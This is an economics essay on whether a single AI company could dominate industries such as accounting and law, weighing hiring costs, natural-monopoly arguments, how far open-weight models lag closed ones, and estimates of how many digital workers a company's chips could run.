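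Renting AI carries risks for the incumbent too. Hydari and Muzaffar describe how the company that controls an AI assistant can take business from a specialist that works through it. The company can build the specialist's main feature into its own product, or have the assistant turn to other tools first. It can also watch where work goes wrong, which answers users accept and which functions they request most, then use that knowledge to build a replacement. Contracts with large businesses often forbid training on the customer's data, but outsiders have difficulty checking whether the company is only observing usage or also learning from it. A maker of legal software is more vulnerable to this than a law firm, which still has its licences and clients.

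### Is copying just a quicker way to hire?

Hiring people differs from copying AI workers in cost, speed and quality, but the claim that rich companies can already hire all the skill they want treats the two as much the same. Labour economics gives a rough measure of the difference in cost.

An employer that wants more accountants usually has to offer higher pay to attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere. Economists measure this by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, e, which is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises its wage by 1%. If e is 4, a 1% raise brings in 4% more workers.

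Suppose a firm has L workers and pays them all the same wage, w. To attract one more, it has to raise the wage by w/(eL). It pays that rise to all L existing workers, which adds w/e to the wage bill. The newcomer's own wage adds w. So the cost of one more worker is

w + w/e = w(1 + 1/e).

If e is 4, a firm with 10,000 accountants on $100,000 each has to raise pay by 0.25%, or $250, to expand its workforce by 1%, or 100 accountants. The new accountants cost $10,025,000 in wages, and the raise for the existing ones costs $2.5 million. Each new accountant therefore costs the firm about $125,000, or 25% more than the old wage.

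The next table gives the cost of one more accountant at other values of e, along with the wage the firm would have to pay everyone if it wanted to double in size. (The last column assumes that e stays the same as the firm grows.)

| Elasticity (e) | Cost of one more accountant | Wage needed to double the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $150,000 | $141,000 |
| 4 | $125,000 | $119,000 |
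| 6 | $117,000 | $112,000 |

A value of 4 for e may be too high. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reviews 73 studies of how workers respond to a single employer's wage. Most estimates of e are between 1 and 4, and the median is about 2. In one of the cleanest experiments, the Mexican government randomly varied the wages it offered when recruiting for a regional development programme and counted who applied and who accepted, which gave a value of 2.15. Another study cited in the review puts e between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. A company that can wait several years might therefore pay 20% extra for each additional worker, while one that wants ten thousand accountants by the next filing season might pay 50% or 100% extra.

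The formula assumes one wage for everyone, but a company can also hire faster by offering newcomers a signing bonus without raising other people's pay, spending more on recruiters, or being less choosy. Carrillo Tudela, Lochner and Kaas (2023), in *Recruitment Policies, Job-Filling Rates and Matching Efficiency*, found that faster hiring is correlated with more effort in searching for candidates, higher wages and lower hiring standards. The correlation with lower standards fits common sense, because the best hundred tax accountants in a country are better than the next ten thousand, so a firm that hires all of them lowers the average quality of its accountants.

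Copying differs from hiring in more than speed, because these limits don't apply to copies in the same way. The ten-thousandth copy is as good as the first, and the company doesn't have to raise the pay of the other 9,999 to get it. Ordering a very large number of copies might push up the price of chips, but for an order of ordinary size the price is roughly constant.

The calculation doesn't settle the argument about hiring, though, because the extra cost is too small to deter a rich company. If Apple wanted an accountancy firm badly enough, paying 25% or even 50% above the usual wage wouldn't stop it. Sceptics can fairly say that rich companies could have paid the premium and chose not to, so something else must have deterred them.

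That choice has a simpler explanation. A technology company that hires accountants pays them at least as much as accountancy firms do, so it has no cost advantage and little reason to enter the business. If a company could run AI copies for $20,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for illustration, ten thousand of them would save it $800 million a year compared with human accountants on $100,000, leaving aside the training cost. It could use the savings to halve its fees or buy an established firm. The past decisions of rich companies that relied on expensive human labour are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do with labour at a fifth of the price.

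That doesn't address the claim about complementary assets. The $800 million saving would help the company buy clients and licences only if incumbents couldn't save the same amount. If they could rent similar copies at a similar price, competition would force firms to pass most of the saving on to their tax clients.

### Cheap labour that is already online

Another version of the hiring argument is about low-wage remote workers. Businesses can already hire people over the internet in poorer countries for a small fraction of an American salary, but the work they send there is only a small share of the economy. If cheap remote labour has changed so little, even cheaper AI labour might not change much either.

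Cunningham says he used to make this argument when he worked at OpenAI. He thought one could estimate the value of artificial labour from the demand for online labour, which didn't seem enormous. He now thinks the difference is one of quality, since many people earn a lot doing their jobs over the internet. On this view, much online labour is cheap because of the kind of work people buy in that market, and an AI that could do the work of a well-paid remote engineer would be worth far more than freelance prices suggest.

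His reply answers the claim that work done through a screen can't be worth much, but it explains less well why one remote worker earns ten times as much as another. Skill is part of the reason, but a well-paid remote engineer also has passwords to the company's systems, years of knowledge of its products, colleagues who trust her judgement and a contract that makes her answerable for mistakes. A freelancer with the same degree has none of these on the first day, and neither would an AI copy. AGI will close the pay gap quickly if skill explains most of it, but if trust and access explain most of it, AI labour will spread only as fast as businesses are willing to trust it and give it access.

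Cunningham argues that AGI would transform the economy, with output eventually doubling every year or so. He doesn't address whether one firm would own the result.

### The contest for AI researchers

AI companies themselves find it hard to hire, because few people know how to train the best models. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered leading researchers packages of between $200 million and $500 million in 2025, though other reports gave lower figures. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta Is Poaching AI Talent With $100 Million Pay Packages* includes an estimate that a team of fifty researchers on $100 million each would cost Meta $5 billion a year. It also quotes a reader who suggests that more top experts might slow the work down, citing Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes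 it later.

Pay on this scale is to be expected when higher wages barely increase the supply of workers. Expertise in the most capable models takes years to acquire, and most people who have it already work for a leading company. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, says that newcomers often have to hire from the market leaders and pay a premium. Sometimes they take a whole team. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million under a licensing deal. The arrangement drew the attention of competition authorities because it resembled a takeover.

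If know-how moves with employees, a leading company can't keep its methods to itself for long, and rivals can catch up by hiring its staff. Economists have found such "learning by hiring" in other industries, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). Companies gain technical knowledge when they recruit engineers from employers that have more of it, and they learn less when rules restrict job changes.

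Wang and colleagues tested this for AI workers, using more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace their moves between some 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when the firms they hired from had invested heavily in AI. After allowing for the number of workers involved, the effect was two to three times as large as for other kinds of information technology.

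But only recruits from companies with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment brought large gains, while others brought little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the broader experience people get at such companies. In October 2025, a few months after the huge pay offers, Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that employing top researchers is not enough to make a company good at AI.

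Most of the companies in those records use AI rather than train leading models, so the effect may be larger or smaller at OpenAI or Anthropic. The pay offers suggest that Meta, at least, expected the researchers to bring a lot of knowledge with them.

Hiring may become a weaker check on a leading company as AI improves. Today a researcher who resigns leaves with years of knowledge about which experiments worked and which failed. If copies of an AI system did most of the research, that knowledge would be in the company's files. A rival could steal the files, but it couldn't hire the copies away.

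## The case that several companies will share the disruption

People who expect several companies to share the disruption think rivals will be able to train a system nearly as good as the leading company's, or download one, without hiring its researchers or stealing its files. AI might then disrupt law, accounting and engineering within the same few years, but through many firms using AI from competing suppliers. The claims about breadth and timing would still be true, but one company would not own the disruption.

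### Does AI progress come in lumps?

Robin Hanson, who described an economy of copied workers in *The Age of Em*, expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects that change to spread across the world rather than come from one dominant system. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a single advance is rarely so valuable that the team that finds it jumps far ahead of the others. Research on innovation shows that most of the value usually comes from many small advances, and Hanson sees no sign that AI is different.

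Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued with Hanson about this, offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded everything humans knew about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Citations follow nearly the same distribution in most scientific fields, once divided by the field's average. If machine learning were lumpier, a few of its papers should attract an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected to find that they didn't. He later acknowledged that citations might depend only on a paper's rank within its field, which would make the distribution look the same however lumpy the field was, but he thought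 this unlikely.

A better objection, from a reader's comment under the post, is that many small improvements can add up to a sudden change. None of the improvements that went into the first nuclear bomb would have produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Steady progress could likewise make AI workers employable quite suddenly. If an AI accountant gets one return in ten wrong, a human has to check them all, but if it gets one in a thousand wrong, perhaps nobody does. However, this would favour a single company only if its rivals were a long way from the same threshold, since rivals a few months behind would cross it a few months later.

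Hanson discussed a different kind of lumpiness in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 Overcoming Bias post responding to *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thinks people picture advanced AI as a single mind because they model it on human decision makers. He pictures a growing collection of services, such as translation and image recognition, that eventually covers everything people want done, including developing new services. A hospital might then get diagnosis from one supplier and scheduling from another.

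Drexler was mainly concerned with safety, but Hanson saw a parallel with the old question of how many tasks a company should keep together. If one system can do a thousand tasks much more efficiently than a thousand separate systems can, services will be combined in large systems. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expected this. Systems trained as a whole had already beaten systems assembled from parts in vision and language. Another critic in Hanson's post added that services needing similar abilities would probably work better as one system. Hanson replied that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge. He added that newcomers to software similarly overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without much internal structure.

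So far, the critics seem closer to the truth about the technology, because the same models prepare tax returns, write software and draft contracts. But a system that can do many jobs could give its owner a monopoly on them only if the owner had it well before anyone else, and several companies already sell general models.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Even if nobody makes a great leap, costs might leave room for only one supplier. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols, if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

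C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

One company seems able to supply AI work at a lower total cost than two. A company running n copies pays F + rn, where F is the cost of training the system and r is the cost of running each copy. Two companies that train equally good systems and split the same work pay 2F + rn in total, so a single company always saves F.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that the size of F relative to demand is what matters. They put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of running OpenAI's models for its users at around $5 billion, and the company's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those figures, a second training run would raise the cost of serving the market from $6 billion to $7 billion. The $8 billion left after running costs would pay for eight such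 runs. By the formula, AI is still a natural monopoly, but a weak one, because duplicate training wastes some money but doesn't keep competitors out.

But the calculation leaves out a lot of research spending. Leading AI companies were losing money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mostly to investment in research and growth. If a company has to keep investing on that scale to stay near the front, the investment belongs in F, and the market has room for fewer than eight companies.

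Their other main argument is that matching a leading AI system costs much less than building it first. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Sometimes costs fall even faster. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, released in March 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, compared with the roughly $16 million that the halving rate would have predicted. (Neither company's training cost includes the research that came before.) Goldstein and Salib compare this to a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months, so the first railway would soon have had competitors.

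Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users makes a company's models much better. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on engineers who can build good practice problems than on records of customers' chats. But they concede that data from real work might matter again for jobs that a model can't practise on a computer, such as an electrician's. A company with copies of its AI working in twenty industries would collect a lot of this data, so their argument is weaker for AGI than for chatbots.

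Goldstein and Salib illustrate the possible effects of competition with a scenario set in 2045, when fast growth has raised yearly world output from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated around 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, roughly what American grocery stores earn, so each makes $100 billion in profit. That is about 0.015% of world output, too little to trigger any payment under the Windfall Clause. They call this one plausible scenario among many, and it illustrates how AI companies could transform the economy without keeping much of the gain.

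### How competition could end

The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, are less confident that competition will last, though they found plenty of it at the time. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that beat its original version. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs.

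But spending on computing for the largest training runs had roughly tripled every year. A market can support about

(revenue − running costs) ÷ F

companies, so if F triples and the money left after running costs only doubles, room for six companies becomes room for four. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know which will grow faster. They point out that many internet markets also began with a rush of competitors who lost money for years, until one or a few survivors started to earn monopoly profits.

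They also expect very large economies of scope. A company trains a general model once, then pays much less to adapt it to each field, so a second industry is cheap to add. Other companies can benefit too. A hospital group that adapts an open-weight model pays nothing for the original training, and it already has the treatment records to adapt it with. Economies of scope therefore favour general models over specialised ones, but they don't necessarily give the makers of those models an advantage over hospitals.

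Their most serious worry is a feedback loop in research, where a developer uses its AI to build a better version faster, then uses that version to do the same. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could keep pulling away until nobody else can compete. Falling training costs would help followers reach each level sooner but wouldn't prevent this, because the leader would be further ahead by then. The loop would produce one dominant company even if every advance was small, so Hanson's evidence about lumps doesn't rule it out.

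### When only the best will do

The economics writer Noah Smith wondered in December 2025 whether AI would become a vital business with thin profits, like airlines. He thought that less likely by April 2026, when he wrote *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* in Noahpinion. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be pulling ahead, and he saw a way for them to charge high prices even if good AI became cheap.

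In some work, a customer needs a better model than an opponent has. If criminals use a very good model to attack a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself. Smith expects the same in lawsuits, financial trading, fraud prevention and advertising. Suppose two companies are fighting over $100 million and have equal chances of winning. If a better model raises one side's chance to 60%, that model is worth $10 million to that side. The other side then has to buy it too to get back to 50%, so the AI company collects from both and neither is better off than before.

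Spending on AI partly fits this argument. Closed models, whose makers don't publish the parameters, took 96% of the money spent on models through the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the price of output of GPT-4's quality has fallen from about $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) three years ago to $0.40 now. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people keep paying for the most intelligent model, while each task gets much cheaper once an open model can do it.

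Smith's argument holds only if one seller is clearly the best. If two models are equally good, each side in the lawsuit can use one maker's offer to bargain down the other's, and the price falls even though the two sides are competing as hard as ever. A company's profit from contests therefore depends on how long it stays ahead.

### How long does a lead last?

Researchers usually measure a lead in months. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between the two.

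Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, has measured how far open-weight models released since May 2024 lag behind closed ones. According to a Japanese summary of his results on HeadTopics, the open models were usually two to six months behind when they came out. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag grows every day until the next open release reduces it. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

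Open models trail by more on specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

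| Test | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Private tests of various abilities | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

A half-year lead is long enough to search much of the world's important software for security flaws, but too short to win the trust of a law firm's clients or get a drug approved. A company relying on that lead to take over an industry would still be recruiting customers when incumbents got equally good AI.

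However, a lag in months doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. If AI progress speeds up, three months could bring as much improvement as a year does now. In early 2026, four months already made a large difference, which Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs 64 or more specialised chips in the setup that Tom's Hardware describes, so most businesses would have to rent it from a hosting company.

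### What could lengthen a lead

All these measurements compare models that customers can use, so a company that keeps its best model for itself is further ahead than they show. It can also use that model for the research that Korinek and Vipra worry about. Secrecy might also slow followers who train their models on a leader's answers (distillation). But Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models with far fewer resources. A company that hides a model also earns nothing from renting it out.

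Holding back a finished model can preserve a company's private lead, but delaying training gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in spring 2026 because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and the company could go on using Mythos while its customers waited. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company had also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

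The US government's restrictions of June 2026 delayed the leaders too. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) also describes an executive order that sought government access to top models up to 30 days before release. A month's delay would use up a third of a three-month lead. The restrictions also give customers a reason to look elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini name export controls as one reason their security company tests open models.

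In the long run, regulation could help the leaders more than it hurts them. Hanson lists the fixed cost of complying with rules among the things that already favour large technology firms. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that the White House hinted in July 2026 at banning American companies from using Chinese models, and that 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. A ban could have a large effect, because Raschka found that the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at release, nearly three times as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

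Some developers are also becoming less open on their own. @IT reports that the company behind Kimi has tightened its licence, that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model, and that Meta has moved from open to closed models. Developers that still publish their parameters tend to wait longer to do so, increasingly for commercial reasons. If that continues, incumbents will depend more on competition between the makers of closed models, and a lead over free models will matter more.

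### When does it pay to compete with customers?

A company with the best AI could rent it to every firm in an industry or keep it and compete with them. Economists call a similar choice for ordinary firms "make or buy". According to Hanson's summary of their work in his post on AI services, firms do better to make something themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a good contract for it. Otherwise, buying tends to be more efficient.

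For an AI company, a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Take an industry with work for 100,000 accountants, and let

- D be the amount the industry would save each year by using the company's AI instead of the next best alternative;
- M be the yearly profit that incumbents earn from complementary assets such as their clients and reputation;
- E be what it would cost the company each year to build and maintain such assets itself;
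- s be the share of the industry it would win.

If it rents to everyone, it can earn at most D, because at a higher price its customers would switch to the alternative. If it competes, and incumbents respond by getting their AI elsewhere, it earns s(D + M) − E. Competing therefore pays better when

s > (D + E) ÷ (D + M).

Suppose M is $2 billion, E is $500 million, and one of the company's copies does an accountant's work for $20,000 a year.

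| Next best alternative | D, the most it can earn by renting | Share it must win for competing to pay better |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good AI at $20,000 | $0 | 25% |
| Weaker AI that costs $30,000 for the same work | $1 billion | 50% |
| Human accountants at $100,000 | $8 billion | 85% |

The larger a company's lead in AI, the more reason it has to rent the AI out rather than compete with its customers. A company with no rivals can charge a whole industry nearly as much as its AI saves, and it gives up that income when it starts competing. A company with several equal rivals earns almost nothing from renting, so it has more reason to enter its customers' business. But it would be one competitor among many there, with no better AI than the existing firms.

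The calculation unrealistically treats the share as independent of the lead. If the alternative is a human at five times the cost, the company could cut its fees and perhaps take nearly the whole industry. As s approaches 100%, D drops out of the comparison, and competing earns more than renting whenever M is greater than E. So even a company with an unmatched system should enter only industries where incumbents earn more from their assets than equivalent ones would cost to build, and rent out its system in the others.

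A company may also find it hard to collect all of D in rent. Customers know better than their supplier how much they save, and they have reason to understate it. When the AI company and the accountancy firm each add a mark-up, the price to the client may rise so much that both lose business. Korinek and Vipra note that a single firm doing both jobs can avoid the double mark-up and charge less. These problems make competing more attractive than it appears in the table.

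How customers respond matters even more. If they kept buying AI from a company that had become their competitor, that company would need only 25% of the industry in all three cases, because it would still collect rent from the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic could hope for this while few good alternatives exist. It is less likely for a company whose customers can switch to a model three months older.

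Contests like those Smith describes favour renting out AI over using it to compete directly. An AI company can sell its best model to both sides of a lawsuit, but a law firm can represent only one.

The calculation also covers only one industry. A company that already rents its AI to nineteen industries needs little more than computing power and some adaptation of its model to add a twentieth. If it competes in the twentieth instead, it has to pay E again, and its customers in the other nineteen may worry that it will compete with them next. A company that wanted to reach many industries at once would therefore probably rent in most of them and compete in a few.

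### Who gains in the industries that rent?

Renting spreads AI across an industry, but large firms might still gain the most. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model an economy in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can afford it first and take business from small ones. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win customers back. In the model, concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI, then falls. They put current adoption in the United States at about 18%, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

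Their data partly support this. Between 2010 and 2018, concentration rose more in American industries where the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew faster. Between 2019 and 2025, that link nearly disappeared but didn't reverse. The AI in their model is also a tool that skilled employees use. Copied AI workers that replace those employees would remove one limit on small firms' growth, and might do the same for large firms.

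A further problem is that one successful AI agent can be copied to take every job it wins. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, first published in December 2025, tests this in a simulated labour market called AI-Work. In each round, agents either bid for jobs or train to improve a skill. The market awards jobs on price and reputation, and each agent has a separate reputation for each type of work. The researchers ran the market 20 times with 100 agents that chose their actions at random. When agents could hold many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share.

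Inequality between agents was lower when jobs were more varied, because agents could build reputations in different niches. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. If a reputation in tax work counts for little in engineering, an economy with many professions should be harder to dominate than one with few. But a famous AI brand might carry its reputation from one profession to another, which the simulation doesn't allow.

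In another experiment, eight language models and two simple bidding programs competed for jobs, and none dominated. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did best, with 15% of the market, largely by bidding low. The company's closed GPT-5 was just behind. But each agent could hold only three jobs at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of unlimited copying.

AI-Work also measures how jobs are divided among agents, not among the companies that own them. Sixty-four specialists with equal shares would look like a competitive market even if all were copies of one company's system. Even if the variety of work keeps any single agent from winning every job, one company could own all the winning agents unless rival companies also supply them.

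## What a copy costs to run

A company that owned every winning agent would still have to pay to run them, since each copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it works. The cost of running each copy is the r in the formula F/n + r.

The premise that copies are nearly free contains two claims. The first is that a copy costs much less than the person whose work it does, and the evidence for this is good, at least for work that AI already does well. The second is that a company can have as many copies as it likes, which is false for now because its chips limit how many it can run.

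### Counting digital workers

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made a rough estimate of that limit for Epoch AI in October 2025. They counted in tokens (pieces of text):

digital workers = tokens the models produce in a day ÷ tokens a person gets through in a working day.

Epoch AI estimated the first number, tokens per day, in two ways. One estimate started from the chips OpenAI had for running its models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Those chips could do around 10^25 calculations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations for each token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and business customers who connect their own software to the model added about a quarter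 more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and settled on 19 trillion.

The second number is harder to estimate, because people don't produce tokens. They think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Denain and his co-authors also used software tasks from METR, a group that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

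Denain and colleagues' combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's subtitle gives "tens of millions", probably because the possible answers in the hundreds of millions pull the average far above the median. The article also compares the estimate with an older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain and gets about 100,000 workers. Denain and colleagues call this around 500 times smaller than their own estimate, which fits 50 million, not 7 million. Their method can't really distinguish between 7 million and 50 million.

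A digital worker in this sense does only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025. Seven million of them could not have replaced seven million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do no matter how much computing power it had.

### The same calculation with newer numbers

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used about half of its computing that year to run models for customers. Half of the year-end total is 870,000. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing to roughly quadruple again in 2026. If half still went to running models, about 3.5 million H100-equivalents would be available to run copies by the end of the year.

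In the 2025 calculation, each H100-equivalent produced about 40 million tokens a day (19 trillion ÷ 480,000). At the same rate, 3.5 million of them would produce 140 trillion tokens a day.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital worker produces 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month, or about 2.9 million per working day. This is well within the range from the METR tasks. Dividing 140 trillion by 2.9 million gives about 48 million digital workers at one company.

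The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the calculation | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| None | 48 million |
| Computing stays at its end-2025 level | 12 million |
| A working day takes 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | 580 million |
| A working day takes 8 million tokens | 18 million |
| The model needs five times as much computing per token | 10 million |
| Only 20% of the computing runs copies for customers | 19 million |
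| Chips have improved more for agents than for raw calculation | 85 million |

The 20% row comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which expected a leading company in 2027 to use about a fifth of its computing for customers and most of the rest for research. The last row is based on *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). The world's raw AI computing grew only 2.6 times that year, so each unit of it could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

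The estimate depends most on how many tokens an agent uses per working day, and people count these tokens differently. An agent keeps rereading its instructions and earlier work. More than 85% of agents' tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter come from text that the system has already processed and stored, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Rereading stored text is cheap. If an agent uses 30 million tokens in a day and 85% are reread, only 4.5 million are new. Counting all 30 million would reduce the estimate to under 5 million workers, while counting only the new ones would give 31 million.

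Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) avoids this problem by counting chips and the agents each can run. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory whose scarcity limits AI chip production. Chips using the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using today's best models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40, so those agents would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers.

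That is the whole world's supply. A company that had 15% of the hardware and used half of that share to run copies would have the equivalent of 10 to 50 million workers, so the two methods roughly agree. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. A bank or hospital that finds such a model good enough gets many more workers from each chip than one that needs the best model.

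The United States has about 1.6 million accountants and auditors and 0.9 million lawyers. Forty-eight million digital workers could work about nineteen times as many hours as both professions combined, and even 5 million would be enough to match them. So computing would hardly limit a company that entered one or two professions with AI good enough for the work. But Li and Bye estimate that the country has 100 million knowledge workers, so 48 million copies would cover less than half of their work. Running those copies would take all the computing that OpenAI now uses to serve around a billion people.

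01.me published a much lower estimate in March 2026, of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods was to calculate how many workers the AI industry's revenue, then about $90 billion a year, would pay for. That measures how much work customers were buying, which can be far less than the chips could do.

### Who has the computing

No AI company controls most of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimates how much computing each of the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows each central estimate as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating then.

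| Company | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

If new chips take six months to come into use instead of three, only about 12 million were operating, and each company's share is a third larger. Epoch AI therefore estimates that OpenAI uses 10 to 15% of the total, and that all five companies together probably use less than half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open-weight models.

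OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing, by Epoch AI's count, and rent some of it out. An AI company that wanted to staff every industry would have to get most of its chips from these companies, several of which sell their own AI.

OpenAI's computing has been growing about fourfold a year while the world's total triples. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of that total and both kept up OpenAI's pace, Epoch AI calculates that they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

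### An hour of agent work and an hour of pay

Electricity is a tiny part of what a copy costs to run, and chips cost far more. In a test reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's newer hardware ran 61,400 agents at once on one megawatt of power. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each agent would cost less than a fifth of a cent an hour.

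In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the cost of using a software engineer and GPT-5 for a debugging task that takes the engineer an hour. The engineer would earn $50 to $100, and GPT-5 would use $1 to $10 worth of tokens.

An hour of the best agents' time costs more than that suggests. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That works out to between $9 and $92 for each hour the agents would run, depending on which ends of the revenue and hours ranges are paired. In Salapa's value-added tax test, described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $5.89 for 25 minutes, or about $14 an hour. An accountant on $100,000 a year earns about $50 an hour, only three or four times as much.

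But in those 25 minutes the agent finished a job that takes a team of specialists weeks. If a single specialist could do it in two weeks, she would be paid $4,000, nearly 700 times what the agent cost. Most of the saving comes from speed, so counting each copy as one employee can badly understate how much work the copies do.

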